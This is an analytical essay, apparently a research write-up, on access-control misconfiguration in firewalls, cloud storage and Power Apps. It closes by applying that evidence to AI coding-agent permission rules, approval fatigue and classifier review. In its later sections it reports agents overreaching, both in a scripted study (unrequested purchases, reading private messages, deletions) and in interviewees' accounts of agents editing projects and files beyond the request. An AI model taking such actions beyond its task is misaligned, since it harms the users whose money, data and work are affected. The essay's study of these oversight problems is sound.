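The nearest thing to a measurement of the change comes from Datadog, a company that sells cloud monitoring software and can read its customers' settings. The figures below come from Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022), the 2023 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* and Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024):

| Autumn | S3 buckets that are public | S3 buckets with the full block on public access |
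|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2% | 52% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 72% |
| 2024 | 1.48% | 79% |

The fall from 2% to 1.5% may be due to a change in definition. In 2022 Datadog counted a bucket as public if its policy allowed any action without conditions, or if its ACL gave full control to everyone or to Authenticated Users. In 2024 it counted only buckets whose policy let everyone read every file and whose owner had not restricted public policies, and it left out buckets set up as websites.

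The public share of buckets hardly moved between 2023 and 2024, the first full year of the new default. If every new bucket had stayed private, the share should have fallen as customers added buckets. Suppose customers have a million buckets, of which 15,000 are public, and add 200,000 private ones. The public share drops from 1.5% to 1.25% even if none of the public buckets are made private. A flat share suggests that customers added few buckets or kept making some public, perhaps deliberately. The sample of customers may also have changed. Comparing buckets created before and after April 2023 would be a much better test, but Datadog doesn't do this.

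Most of the additional blocks evidently went onto buckets that were not public anyway. A block on such a bucket can still prevent a future mistake, but a count of public buckets doesn't measure how many mistakes the blocks prevented. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, reports that adoption of such blocks is levelling off.

Microsoft's Azure looks like a clearer success, though the evidence is inconsistent. Since November 2023 Microsoft has blocked public access by default for new storage accounts. The public share of Azure's storage containers, its equivalent of buckets, fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year, which Datadog attributes to the new default. However, Datadog's 2023 report gives the share of containers with a block as both "two out of five" and 21%, and the 2024 figure was 42%. A doubling from 21% would fit Datadog's explanation, but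 if the earlier share was 40%, blocks barely spread and something else must have halved the exposure.

### Comparing new machines with old ones

Datadog does compare new and old resources for another setting, this one on virtual machines rented from Amazon. Each machine can get temporary credentials from a built-in service. The service's first version answers simple requests, so an attacker who tricks a web application into sending one can steal the credentials. Amazon released a safer version in 2019 but left the old one available unless customers turned it off. In 2022, 93% of machines still allowed the old version, which Datadog attributed to the default.

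Amazon then required the safer version by default in its popular Amazon Linux 2023 operating system. As of September 2024, 42% of machines launched in the previous two weeks enforced it, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Growing awareness may explain part of the gap, but only if it affected new machines far more than old ones.

These machines also provide unusually good evidence that owners had not chosen the weaker setting. Datadog found that 70% of machines had used only the safer version in the previous two weeks, but 32% enforced it. At least 38% therefore still accepted the old version without using it in those two weeks. Some owners may have kept it for a program that runs once a month, but most had probably never considered turning it off.

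Defaults may affect cloud firewalls in the same way. Google Cloud's default network comes with rules that admit SSH and Windows remote desktop connections from anywhere on the internet. In 2023, 13% of Google's virtual machines had at least one port open to the internet, compared with 7% of Amazon's and 3% of Microsoft's. Datadog suspects that the default rules explain the difference. The percentages include machines that run public websites, so differences in how customers use the three services could also contribute. Organisations can stop Google from creating the default network in new projects, but that setting doesn't affect existing projects.

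### The Power Apps exposure

The clearest large exposure caused by a default involved Microsoft Power Apps portals, a product for building websites with little programming. A portal stores records in tables and displays them through lists. Builders can set table permissions to limit who sees the records, but in 2021 a list ignored those permissions unless the builder turned on a separate option, off by default, for that list. If the builder left the option off and turned on a data feed that let other programs retrieve the list, anyone on the internet could read it without signing in.

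UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) reports that the company found one such portal on 24 May 2021 and then searched for more. It found over a thousand openly readable lists on a few hundred portals and notified 47 organisations, which together had exposed 38 million records. The transport company J.B. Hunt had exposed more than 250,000 records containing what appeared to be social security numbers. Indiana's health department had exposed Covid-19 contact-tracing data on about 750,000 people. Microsoft's own payroll support portal had exposed the details of 332,000 people.

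UpGuard reported the behaviour to Microsoft on 24 June. Five days later Microsoft closed the case because the behaviour was "by design". Microsoft's documentation warned that the feeds would be public without the extra option, but the warning was evidently not enough. Several government bodies told UpGuard they had reviewed their portals' security without noticing the problem, and Microsoft's own teams had made the same error.

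Some builders may never have written table permissions or seen the option, and so left an unsafe default in place. Others may have written permissions and assumed that these protected the lists. That was a scope error, because the permissions didn't cover lists until someone switched the option on. UpGuard doesn't report how many builders were in each group. A different default would have kept strangers out in both cases.

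UpGuard doesn't say how many portals it checked, so its results don't provide an error rate. Jercich's *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records* cites a Microsoft representative who said that only a small subset of customers had set up their portals this way. The representative added that Microsoft's main design tool already had strong privacy defaults and that the company was working on the alternative tools.

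Microsoft then turned the option on by default for new portals and released a tool that finds openly readable lists. As with Check Point and Amazon, the new default did not by itself change what customers had already built. Microsoft now calls the product Power Pages and, in *Configuring table permissions*, describes access to records in lists and forms as automatically restricted.

### Rules that outlive their purpose

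Better defaults don't remove leftover rules, because somebody wrote those rules on purpose. Finding them requires knowing whether anybody still needs them. *Semantics-Preserving Simplification of Real-World Firewall Rule Sets* (2016) describes a check of a single rule that took months. The researchers suspected that a rule near the top of a large firewall's list was dead, so they changed it to record matching traffic, and they saw none. They also took two snapshots of a large rule set, which grew from 2,800 rules in 2013 to about 4,000 in 2014. An administrator who tested rules one at a time could not keep up with that growth.

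No published study appears to give the share of firewall rules that refer to machines that no longer exist. BizTech described an organisation with hundreds of unused rules, but this is a single case, and those rules probably included shadowed and duplicate ones. An unused rule may also refer to a machine that still exists but that nobody has contacted.

Old access keys are a rough cloud equivalent. An access key is a long code that a program or person uses to sign in to a cloud account, and it works until someone cancels it. According to Datadog, 49% of AWS users with active keys in 2023 had one that had gone unused for 90 days, up from 40% a year earlier. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that the share of AWS users with keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. Over the same period, the share rose from about 17% to 29% on Google Cloud, while on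 Microsoft's service it peaked at about 17% in 2024 and then fell to about 13%.

An old key isn't necessarily a leftover, because a program may use the same one every day for years. Lack of use is a better sign, though some rarely used access is still needed. If an administrator deletes a key that an auditor uses only in December, the mistake may go unnoticed for most of a year.

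## How much of the error comes from misunderstood precedence

Audits and scans don't record what a rule's author intended, so the best evidence on misunderstood precedence comes from studies that give people tasks with a known goal. Even then, a mistake could be a precedence error, a scope error or a slip. The most useful experiment therefore compares two groups doing the same tasks on the same screen, where the only difference is how the system resolves conflicts between rules.

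### The same tasks under two methods

Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, ran an experiment with Windows file permissions. Each Windows rule allows or denies a person or group access to a file or folder. If an allow rule and a deny rule for the same file both apply to an employee, for example one for her and one for a group she belongs to, the deny rule takes precedence. If one rule covers a folder and the other covers a file inside it, the rule for the file takes precedence, whether it allows or denies access.

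The researchers' own method gives priority to the more specific rule throughout, so a rule for one employee overrides a rule for her group. If neither rule is more specific overall, for example when one names a single person and the other a single file, the deny rule wins.

The participants were 54 students from technical subjects who used computers daily but had never been system administrators. They played a teaching assistant who looks after the files of a music department, with about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. Their ten minutes of training mentioned that rules can combine to give a different result from any one of them, but did not explain which rule wins. The researchers divided them into three groups of 18:

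- The first group used a grid that shows everyone's effective access as coloured squares, with the new method.
- The second group used the same grid with the Windows method.
- The third group used the ordinary Windows XP permissions window, where effective access is three mouse clicks away.

The first two groups differ only in the conflict method, and the last two only in the display. This design separates two changes that an earlier study had combined. In *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2008) found that 36 participants did far better with the grid than with the Windows window. But as Bauer (2009) explains in *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep*, that study had also changed the conflict method, so nobody knew which change had helped.

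Six of the 12 tasks in the new study tested conflicts:

- Charles joins a group that may not read certain song lyrics, but he should keep his own permission to read them.
- Kent, a demoted assistant, joins a student group that may not open the gradebook. He should lose his own permission to open it.
- Lance should lose access to a folder. A rule denies him the folder, but a group he belongs to may read one file inside it.
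- Adria is in the same position as Lance, except that she should be able to read the file.
- Jana and Pablo each belong to one group that may open a file and another that may not. Both should be able to open it.

An attempt counted as correct only if the final effective access matched the goal and the participant had made no unnecessary changes. The paper gives proportions, which correspond to these numbers of correct attempts out of 18:

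| Task | Method that meets the goal without further changes | Grid, new method | Grid, Windows method | Ordinary Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | New | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Lance | New | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Kent | Windows | 9 | 16 | 14 |
| Adria | Windows | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| Jana | Neither | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Pablo | Neither | 13 | 4 | 7 |
| All six | | 76 of 108 (70%) | 45 of 108 (42%) | 36 of 108 (33%) |

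Changing the method raised the success rate by 29 percentage points, compared with 8 for changing the display. *More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011), the published version of the study, reports statistically significant differences between the methods on every task but Adria's, five of the six. The largest difference was 78 percentage points, on Jana's task.

All six tasks contained a conflict, so there is no success rate for tasks without one. The closest substitute is the two tasks on which the Windows method already gave the right answer. Participants using the grid with the Windows method succeeded in 31 of 36 attempts at those two tasks (86%) and in 14 of 72 attempts at the other four (19%). This gap overstates the effect of misunderstanding because the other four tasks also required more work.

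### What the failures can mean

Jana's task shows why a failure in such an experiment needn't be a precedence error. Many participants gave Jana her own allow rule. In the ordinary Windows interface, they often assumed that this had solved the problem, but a deny rule on one of her groups still kept her out. Some may have made a precedence error by thinking that a rule for one person overrides a rule for a group. Others may have made a scope error because they didn't know that Jana was in that group and therefore covered by its deny rule.

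Only two of 18 participants succeeded with the Windows method, even though the grid's squares for Jana visibly stayed red after they clicked on them. Seeing the effective access evidently did not tell them which rule to change. Even someone who understood Windows perfectly had to either delete the group's deny rule, which could let in its other members, or take Jana out of the group, which could change her access to other files. With the new method, one click fixed the problem.

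The participants thought aloud as they worked, but the paper doesn't report how many held each belief. Reeder and colleagues cite an earlier study by Maxion and Reeder (2005) as evidence that people have difficulty detecting and resolving conflicts in Windows permissions. Knowing which rule takes precedence is a separate skill from detecting a conflict.

Each method can also leave the wrong person with access. Lance could still read the gradebook under the Windows method unless the participant intervened, and Kent could still open it under the new one. Reeder and colleagues acknowledge the second risk and argue that a grid showing effective access makes the leftover permission easier to spot. But half of the participants who had both the grid and the new method failed Kent's task.

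### An ordered list of rules

First-match lists work differently from Windows permissions, so they have to be tested separately. *Usability of the Access Control System for OpenLDAP* (Chen, 2019) reports the closest test with a known goal. OpenLDAP is free software for running a directory, a database of an organisation's users, passwords and computers. Administrators control access to the entries with an ordered list of rules.

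OpenLDAP's version of first-match has a complication. It first looks for a rule that covers the requested entry, then for a line in that rule that names the person asking. If no line does, OpenLDAP refuses the request and ignores the rest of the list. Suppose the list contains these rules:

1. For Alice's entry: Alice may change it.
2. For every entry: all staff may read it.

When Bob tries to read Alice's entry, rule 1 covers the entry but doesn't name Bob, so OpenLDAP denies him access. A firewall would move on to rule 2 and let him in, because a firewall rule applies only if both the source and the destination match. To get the same result in OpenLDAP, the administrator has to end rule 1 with "by * break", which makes OpenLDAP continue down the list for everyone else.

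Chen recruited people who knew the Unix command line but not LDAP, and taught them a simplified version of the rule language, including examples of lists that failed because of their order. Participants then wrote rules to meet seven access goals for a small company. Excluding four pilot participants and two who gave up, only 10 of 48 (20.8%, ±11.5 percentage points) wrote a fully correct list.

On average, the participants rated their lists 71% correct, but their ratings were almost unrelated to actual correctness (the correlation was 0.03).

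The success rate for each goal can be worked out from a table in the thesis. Chen gave one point for each goal and an eighth for granting no extra access, then listed what the average total would be with each point left out. Each of the eight points is missing from one of these averages and present in the other seven, so together they add up to seven times the full average T:

7T = 34.57

T = 4.94

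Without the fourth goal the average is 4.46. The fourth goal therefore contributed 4.94 − 4.46 = 0.48 points per person, which is 23 of the 48 participants. The same calculation gives the other numbers:

| Goal | Submissions that met it, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| 1. The administrator can change everything | 36 |
| 2. Users can change their own contact details and password | 33 |
| 3. Human resources can change every employee's entry | 26 |
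| 4. A file-sharing service can read all passwords | 23 |
| 5. Managers can change the entries of their own staff | 25 |
| 6. People who have not signed in can use passwords to do so | 27 |
| 7. Employees can read one another's contact details | 30 |
| No access beyond these goals | 37 |

Most participants wrote the rules in the order of the goals. Chen attributes the high scores on the first two goals partly to position, since a rule at the top has no rule above it that could override it. The first goal is also about as simple as an access goal can be, so position is unlikely to be the only reason.

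Chen reports that some participants left out the "break" instruction after their first rule, which disabled much of what followed. This mistake accounts for half of the submissions that met only about two goals. Others let a rule for employees' read access come before the rules for human resources and managers. Both are precedence errors. Many participants also confused where the person and the entry belong in a rule, which is a syntax error. A common scope error in the fourth goal was to cover only employees' passwords when the goal said all passwords.

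Precedence errors rarely gave unintended access in this experiment. Eleven submissions gave access beyond the goals (last row of the table), and Chen attributes all of these to misunderstood syntax. Few participants wrote a broad grant and relied on another rule to limit it. Their precedence errors mostly kept out people who should have had access, as one would expect because OpenLDAP refuses everyone a rule doesn't name. A firewall administrator who puts a broad accept rule above a narrow deny instead lets in traffic the deny was meant to block.

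No experiment appears to have scored firewall rules against a known goal and separated precedence errors from other errors. Al-Shaer and Hamed's team ran an exercise with a written policy but did not score the rules against it.

### Why laboratory rates don't carry over

Reeder and colleagues put a conflict into each of the six tasks. They say they have no data on how often administrators face such tasks, so they don't claim that their method is always better. If one change in a hundred involves a conflict that affects the result, a 58% failure rate on those changes would cause errors in only about 0.6% of all changes.

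The participants in both experiments were also beginners. An administrator who has worked with one firewall for years has probably seen many times how it resolves conflicting rules, at least when users complained. Nobody had explained their firewall's method to the Windows participants, so their results show what untaught people guess. The OpenLDAP participants still made ordering mistakes after an explanation, but they had received it only about half an hour earlier.

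A volunteer's mistake in an experiment has no practical consequences, but at work Charles would soon report that he couldn't open the lyrics, and someone would fix the rule. Errors that block people get corrected faster than errors that let them in, so a laboratory count will include a larger share of blocking errors than an auditor would find. Most precedence errors in Chen's experiment were blocking errors. Chen also did not let participants use OpenLDAP's testing tool, which reports whether a given person can reach a given entry. The tool might have helped, though the task involved more than 400 combinations of people and entries.

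Other differences make the task easier in the laboratory than at work. The volunteers had just read the goal, while an administrator may have to remember why someone chose a setting months ago. Reeder and colleagues say they couldn't recreate that situation. Checking permissions was also the volunteers' only task, whereas at work it usually interrupts something else, which is hard to imitate. In *Studying Access-Control Usability in the Lab*, Vaniea, Bauer and colleagues describe four studies of a display meant to keep people aware of their access rules while they do another task. Problems with the method affected the results of all four.

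Experience and complaints from users make precedence errors rarer in the field, but forgotten reasons for rules and longer rule lists make them more common. Nobody has measured the size of either effect, so we can't simply lower the laboratory rates to estimate how often these errors occur in the field.

### Records of real incidents

Data on real breaches would avoid these problems if they recorded why the author wrote the rule. Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report uses a coding scheme, VERIS, that treats misconfiguration as a single type of human error, so a deny rule in the wrong place and a grant to a group with a misleading name would fall under the same heading.

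Other data sets also do not show how often misunderstood precedence causes errors. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey of breached organisations lists excessive permissions as a cause, but that category does not explain why the permissions were excessive. Even Mahajan and colleagues, who asked operators what had happened for their routing study, had no category for misunderstood precedence.

Investigators have little reason to record whether the person who wrote a faulty rule misunderstood precedence. After a breach, they need to know which rule let the attacker in and how to close the opening, and neither depends on what that person believed. The rules may not show the misunderstanding either, as in the earlier example of an administrator who deleted a deny rule after failing to make an exception to it.

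### The most and the least it could be

The table gives the share that misunderstood precedence could account for in each kind of evidence. The percentages have different denominators, so they can't be averaged or compared directly.

| Evidence, and what it counts | Least | Most | Assumption behind the least | Assumption behind the most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reeder and colleagues: 63 failed attempts with the grid and the Windows method | 0% | 92% | Everyone who failed knew which rule wins, but overlooked the conflict or couldn't repair it | Misunderstood precedence caused every failure on the four tasks that needed a repair |
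| Chen: 11 submissions that gave too much access | 0% | 0% | Chen is right that misunderstood syntax caused them all | The same |
| Chen: 38 submissions with any error | Above 0% | No bound | Chen saw some precedence errors | Chen doesn't count each kind of mistake |
| Shen and colleagues: 22 insecure fixes made without the Multiview report | 0% | 45% | Every insecure fix had another cause | Misunderstood precedence caused all 10 on the blocklist and logical-operator problems, and none of the others |
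| *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*: 11,088 campus ACLs | 0% of lists | 38% of lists | Every conflict is deliberate or harmless | Every list with a conflict is in the wrong order |
| Wool's firewall audits | No bound | No bound | The audits record the access and not what the administrator expected | The same |
| Scans for public buckets | No bound | No bound | A scan can't see the owner's other rules or beliefs | The same |
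| Breach records | No bound | No bound | Misconfiguration is a single category | The same |

For the first row, participants using the grid with the Windows method failed 63 of 108 attempts. Five of these failures were on Kent's and Adria's tasks, where the Windows method already gave the right result and a wrong belief about precedence could hardly have done harm. The other 58 failures give the upper figure of 92%. The lower figure is zero because the paper doesn't record what any of these participants believed.

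A better estimate for this experiment comes from comparing the two methods. With the new method, failures on Charles's, Lance's, Jana's and Pablo's tasks fell by 42, and failures on Kent's and Adria's rose by 11:

42 − 11 = 31 fewer failures

31 / 63 = 49%

About half of the failures disappeared when the researchers changed only the way the system resolves conflicts. This drop is only a rough measure of misunderstanding. Some of the 31 failures that disappeared probably came from people who understood the Windows method but couldn't make an exception for Jana without affecting others. Some of the 32 that remained may have been precedence errors under the new method, for instance by people who expected the student group's deny to override Kent's own permission.

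The campus row limits how many lists could contain errors from misunderstood precedence, but it doesn't show what share of all errors misunderstood precedence caused. Even if only 5% of the lists contained any error, misunderstood precedence could have caused all of those errors.

To get from the laboratory to a share of errors in the field, let c be the share of rule changes that run into a conflict that affects the result. Let p be the chance that misunderstood precedence spoils such a change, and q the chance that any change goes wrong for another reason. If no change goes wrong in both ways, then

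share of errors due to precedence = c × p / (c × p + q)

Take p as 0.29, the gap between the success rates of the two methods, and suppose that q is 0.10. The result then depends on how often conflicts arise:

| Share of changes that meet a conflict (c) | Share of errors due to precedence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 59% |

The value of q is invented, and p comes from students who had not learned the method, so none of these percentages is an estimate for real administrators. They show how strongly the answer depends on c, which nobody appears to have measured.

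Measuring c would be fairly easy because it doesn't require asking anyone what they believed. The Clarify prototype in *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* already calculates whether a new rule's position would change the result. A company could run the same calculation on every rule its administrators added for a year to find how often precedence had mattered. It would still need to test its own administrators to find p, and check their other errors separately to find q.

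## What this predicts for people setting AI agent permissions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with other software, for example by sending an email or running a command on the user's computer. Users can write rules about what an agent may do. Like people who write firewall rules or bucket policies, they have to know what each rule covers and which one takes precedence when several apply. The evidence on firewalls and cloud policies should help predict users' mistakes with agent permissions.

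Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands. Anthropic documents the agent's permission rules in detail.

### How Claude Code applies its rules

Claude Code acts through tools. Its Read tool opens files, Edit changes them, WebFetch retrieves web pages, and Bash runs the commands that a person could type on the computer's command line. A rule names a tool and can add a pattern in brackets that limits the rule to certain files, websites or commands. Anthropic describes three kinds:

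- An allow rule lets Claude Code act without asking.
- An ask rule makes it ask the user first.
- A deny rule stops it from acting.

Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides. That sounds like first-match, but a rule's place in the file usually makes no difference, and a narrow rule has no advantage over a broad one. The method is deny-overrides with an extra step. If d means that a deny rule fits the action, k that an ask rule fits and a that an allow rule fits, then

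blocks the action = d

asks the user = k and not d

acts without asking = a and not k and not d

The order of rules does matter in one case. A deny rule for files can begin with an exclamation mark, which makes it an exception to the rules listed before it. `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks every settings file whose name ends in ".env" except sample.env. In the opposite order, sample.env is blocked too.

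If no rule fits an action, the permission mode usually decides. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, an earlier edition of the same documentation, lists six modes:

| Mode | What Claude Code does when no rule fits |
|---|---|
| Manual (formerly "default") | Asks before running commands or editing files |
| acceptEdits | Edits files in the working folder without asking |
| plan | Reads and explores, but doesn't edit the project's files |
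| auto | Has a second program, a classifier, review the action instead of the user |
| dontAsk | Refuses |
| bypassPermissions | Acts without asking |

Anthropic advises using the last mode only on an isolated machine where the agent can't do damage. According to its instructions for developers who build their own agents, deny and ask rules are checked before the mode, so a deny rule should hold even in a mode that skips prompts. In every mode, Claude Code runs a fixed set of read-only commands, such as listing a folder, without asking. A user who wants a prompt for one of these has to add a rule.

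Permission rules can come from managed settings that an organisation imposes on all its developers, a project's shared settings, or a developer's personal settings for one project or all of them. A deny rule at any of these levels overrides an allow rule at any other. Because a project's shared allow rules come from whoever wrote the project, Claude Code ignores them until the user accepts a dialog that lists them. It applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

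Users also create rules without opening a settings file. When Claude Code asks to run a command, users can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a permanent allow rule for that project. The same approval for a file edit lasts only until the session ends.

Users can also run an agent's commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits the files and websites the commands can reach. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can touch from when it must ask for permission. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has one setting for each. Claude Code's rules cover both, and its sandbox adds a firmer limit on what commands can reach.

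### A precedence error and a scope error

Suppose a developer wants Claude Code to list the company's S3 buckets but run no other command of `aws`, Amazon's command-line program. The developer denies `Bash(aws *)`, where the asterisk stands for any text, and allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, expecting the narrower rule to make an exception. Both rules match `aws s3 ls`, and Claude Code blocks it because deny rules take precedence over allow rules. Anthropic uses this pair of rules to warn against the mistake.

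The developer will notice the mistake as soon as the agent needs the list. What it leads to depends on the repair:

| Rules in the file | Listing the buckets | Any other `aws` command, in Manual mode |
|---|---|---|
| Deny `Bash(aws *)`, allow `Bash(aws s3 ls)` | Blocked | Blocked |
| Allow `Bash(aws s3 ls)` | Runs | Asks first |
| Allow `Bash(aws *)` | Runs | Runs, including one that deletes files |

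A developer who deletes the deny rule gets the result in the second row, which is close to the original aim. A developer who first widens the allow rule, sees no change and only then deletes the deny rule gets the result in the third row, much like the firewall administrator who gave a supplier's whole network access to the payroll server.

The same belief can be wrong without causing any visible error. Suppose the developer has long allowed `Bash(git *)`, which covers every command of Git, a program that records the versions of a project. The developer now wants the agent to only read the history, and adds `Bash(git log *)`. The agent can still run every Git command because, as with the S3 statement about the reports folder, the narrow allow rule doesn't restrict the broad one.

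A scope error needs only one rule. A developer who wants the agent to read the history of "main", the branch that holds a project's official version, might allow `Bash(git * main)`, thinking of the asterisk as a place for reading options. But it also stands in for the word that tells Git what to do:

| Command | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `git log --oneline main` | Shows the history of main | Runs, as the developer wanted |
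| `git merge main` | Combines main with the current work | Runs |
| `git push origin main` | Sends changes to the shared copy of main | Runs |

No other rule matches any of these commands, so knowing the order of evaluation would not have helped. The right rule is `Bash(git log *)`. Claude Code now warns at startup when an allow rule has an asterisk in that position.

A deny rule can also cover less than its author thinks. In a developer's personal Claude Code settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` protects a "secrets" folder among Claude Code's own settings but does not protect a project's "secrets" folder. This is because a single slash at the start refers to a folder associated with the settings file.

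Published settings files also contain rules that don't fully achieve their aim. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a guide to a file that is supposed to block all web access. The file allows every shell command, then denies Claude Code's two web tools and three named download programs. Anthropic warns that denying particular commands is not a reliable boundary when the agent may run all the others. The file also turns on the sandbox, which is better suited to blocking web access. The researchers may have relied on the sandbox from the start and added the deny list only as an extra precaution.

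### Four predictions

The evidence on firewalls and cloud storage suggests the following:

1. Over-grants will outnumber precedence errors. Broad access is the quickest way to stop an interruption, while precedence matters only when rules conflict.
2. Rules will cover more than their authors expect, as a grant to Amazon's Authenticated Users group does.
3. Precedence errors will mostly block actions that the user wants, because deny rules win. The exception is the user who expects a narrow allow rule to limit a broad one.
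4. Defaults will decide much of what agents can do, because many people leave them alone, as many owners of older S3 buckets did.

The first prediction would be wrong if most people who let an agent do too much had misread which rule applied. The third would be wrong if mistakes about which rule takes precedence mostly allowed access that people meant to block.

### Two user studies from 2026

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 U.S. residents who don't work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day that included a trip to the airport. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those goals. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently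 deleting an old timesheet.

Yan compared three designs:

- 34 participants approved or refused every action.
- 44 had a language model review each action first. It let eight actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant.
- 35 wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

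| Group | Overreach actions | Ran after the participant approved | Ran under an allow rule | Participant refused | Blocked by a "never" rule | Share that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 238 | 96 | 0 | 142 | 0 | 40% |
| Automated review | 308 | 142 | 0 | 166 | 0 | 46% |
| Own rules | 245 | 133 | 15 | 66 | 31 | 60% |

The people who wrote rules were the least protected: after statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that gap was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

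More than half of the rule-writing group joined after random assignment had ended, when Yan was recruiting only for that group. The result was similar, at 25 points, among the 16 who joined earlier.

The second study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), covers people who use agents at work. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Both samples were volunteers, recruited partly through the researchers' contacts and social media. The results are self-reported, so participants may have described their behaviour as more careful than it was.

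### Most overreach ran because users approved it

Yan's participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. An ask rule postpones the decision, so most overreach actions triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of the 199 they saw. These approvals account for 90% of the overreach actions that ran in that group.

The prompts described each action in plain words, with the amount or recipient, so a participant who approved the lounge pass knew what the assistant would buy. By the test for separating causes, these 133 approvals are over-grants, judged against the assigned task. The other 15 actions ran under allow rules. Some of these may be scope errors, because the people who wrote the rules may not have foreseen what a category would include. Others may have been happy with anything in the category.

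None of the 148 can have been a precedence error. Yan's system applies the most restrictive rule when several match, but each of the 18 scripted actions belonged to at most one category, so no action matched more than one rule. The result therefore agrees with the first prediction but doesn't test the comparison in it.

Whether the approvals were mistakes also depends on the standard. All 31 participants whom the assistant asked for permission to call the airport and confirm the flight approved, perhaps because the call seemed helpful. Other approvals contradicted what the same people had told Yan before the task, when asked about similar actions in general terms. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later saw a prompt for a matching action, and in 24 of those cases (43%) the participant approved it. The study can't show whether the details had changed their minds or they had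 stopped weighing each request.

Selection explains only part of the high approval rate. Participants who felt strongly about privacy could avoid the prompt by writing a "never" rule, which left a more permissive group to answer it. But the 60% in the last column of the table is a share of all 245 actions, including those the rules blocked, and it is still well above the 40% and 46% of the other groups. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already taken precautions. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

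Among software practitioners surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee sometimes turned the prompts off because they felt that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool.

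Users can permanently stop an agent's permission prompts by changing its settings file. *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's post, describes allowing patterns such as `Bash(git:*)` and `Bash(gcloud:*)` to avoid prompts. The developer calls this the "granular approach" and found that it didn't work. The second pattern allows every command of Google Cloud's command-line program, which opens a whole cloud account to the agent and is an over-grant by most standards.

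### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. The two figures may count different prompts, so they don't establish a trend. In Yan's study, participants who had to decide on every action approved about 73% of them, but a much larger share of those actions was questionable.

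A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 permission prompts are for dangerous commands. A perfectly careful user approves 99% of the prompts, and one who approves everything without reading approves 100%. Their approval rates differ by only one percentage point, although the second user has allowed ten dangerous commands.

Anthropic ran a better test by planting dangerous commands among the prompts. According to a summary on the website Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto-mode classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, so they evidently do refuse things when they stop to read.

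Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to present manual review as weak. But the decline within a session fits what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues. Anthropic calls this decline approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Approval fatigue makes it harder to tell what counts as an over-grant. An administrator who opens every port to a supplier has decided to do so, even if hastily, but a user who clicks "yes" to the sixtieth prompt of the day may not know what it was for. If a researcher showed that user the action and asked whether they had meant to allow it, they might say no, and the approval would then be closer to a slip. Yan's 18-action day was probably too short to produce much of this fatigue. Salerno and colleagues warn against products that treat repeated approvals as a preference and make them permanent,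 since the approvals may reflect only habit or a deadline.

### Rules that covered too much

Yan's 16 "never" rules provide a small test of the second prediction. Ten of them covered private information, where both scripted actions were overreach, so those rules blocked 20 unwanted actions and nothing else. The six rules in other categories blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 actions that the task required. For example, a participant who wrote "never" for spending money blocked both the lounge pass, which was overreach, and the ride to the airport, which the task required.

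These participants may have understood that "never spend money" included the ride. They didn't know which actions the assistant would attempt, so the hard part was choosing one answer for cases they hadn't seen. Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask me first" even for private information, where "never" would have had no downside for them.

Some of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed had given agents too much access. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace while asking it to change one project, and the agent changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission and found extra files and an edited project description. Both agents stayed within their permissions. The interviewees probably knew what the workspace contained, so they understood the rule but were surprised by how much of the access the agents used. Firewall administrators rarely have this problem, because a supplier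 with access to the whole network usually connects only to the machines it needs.

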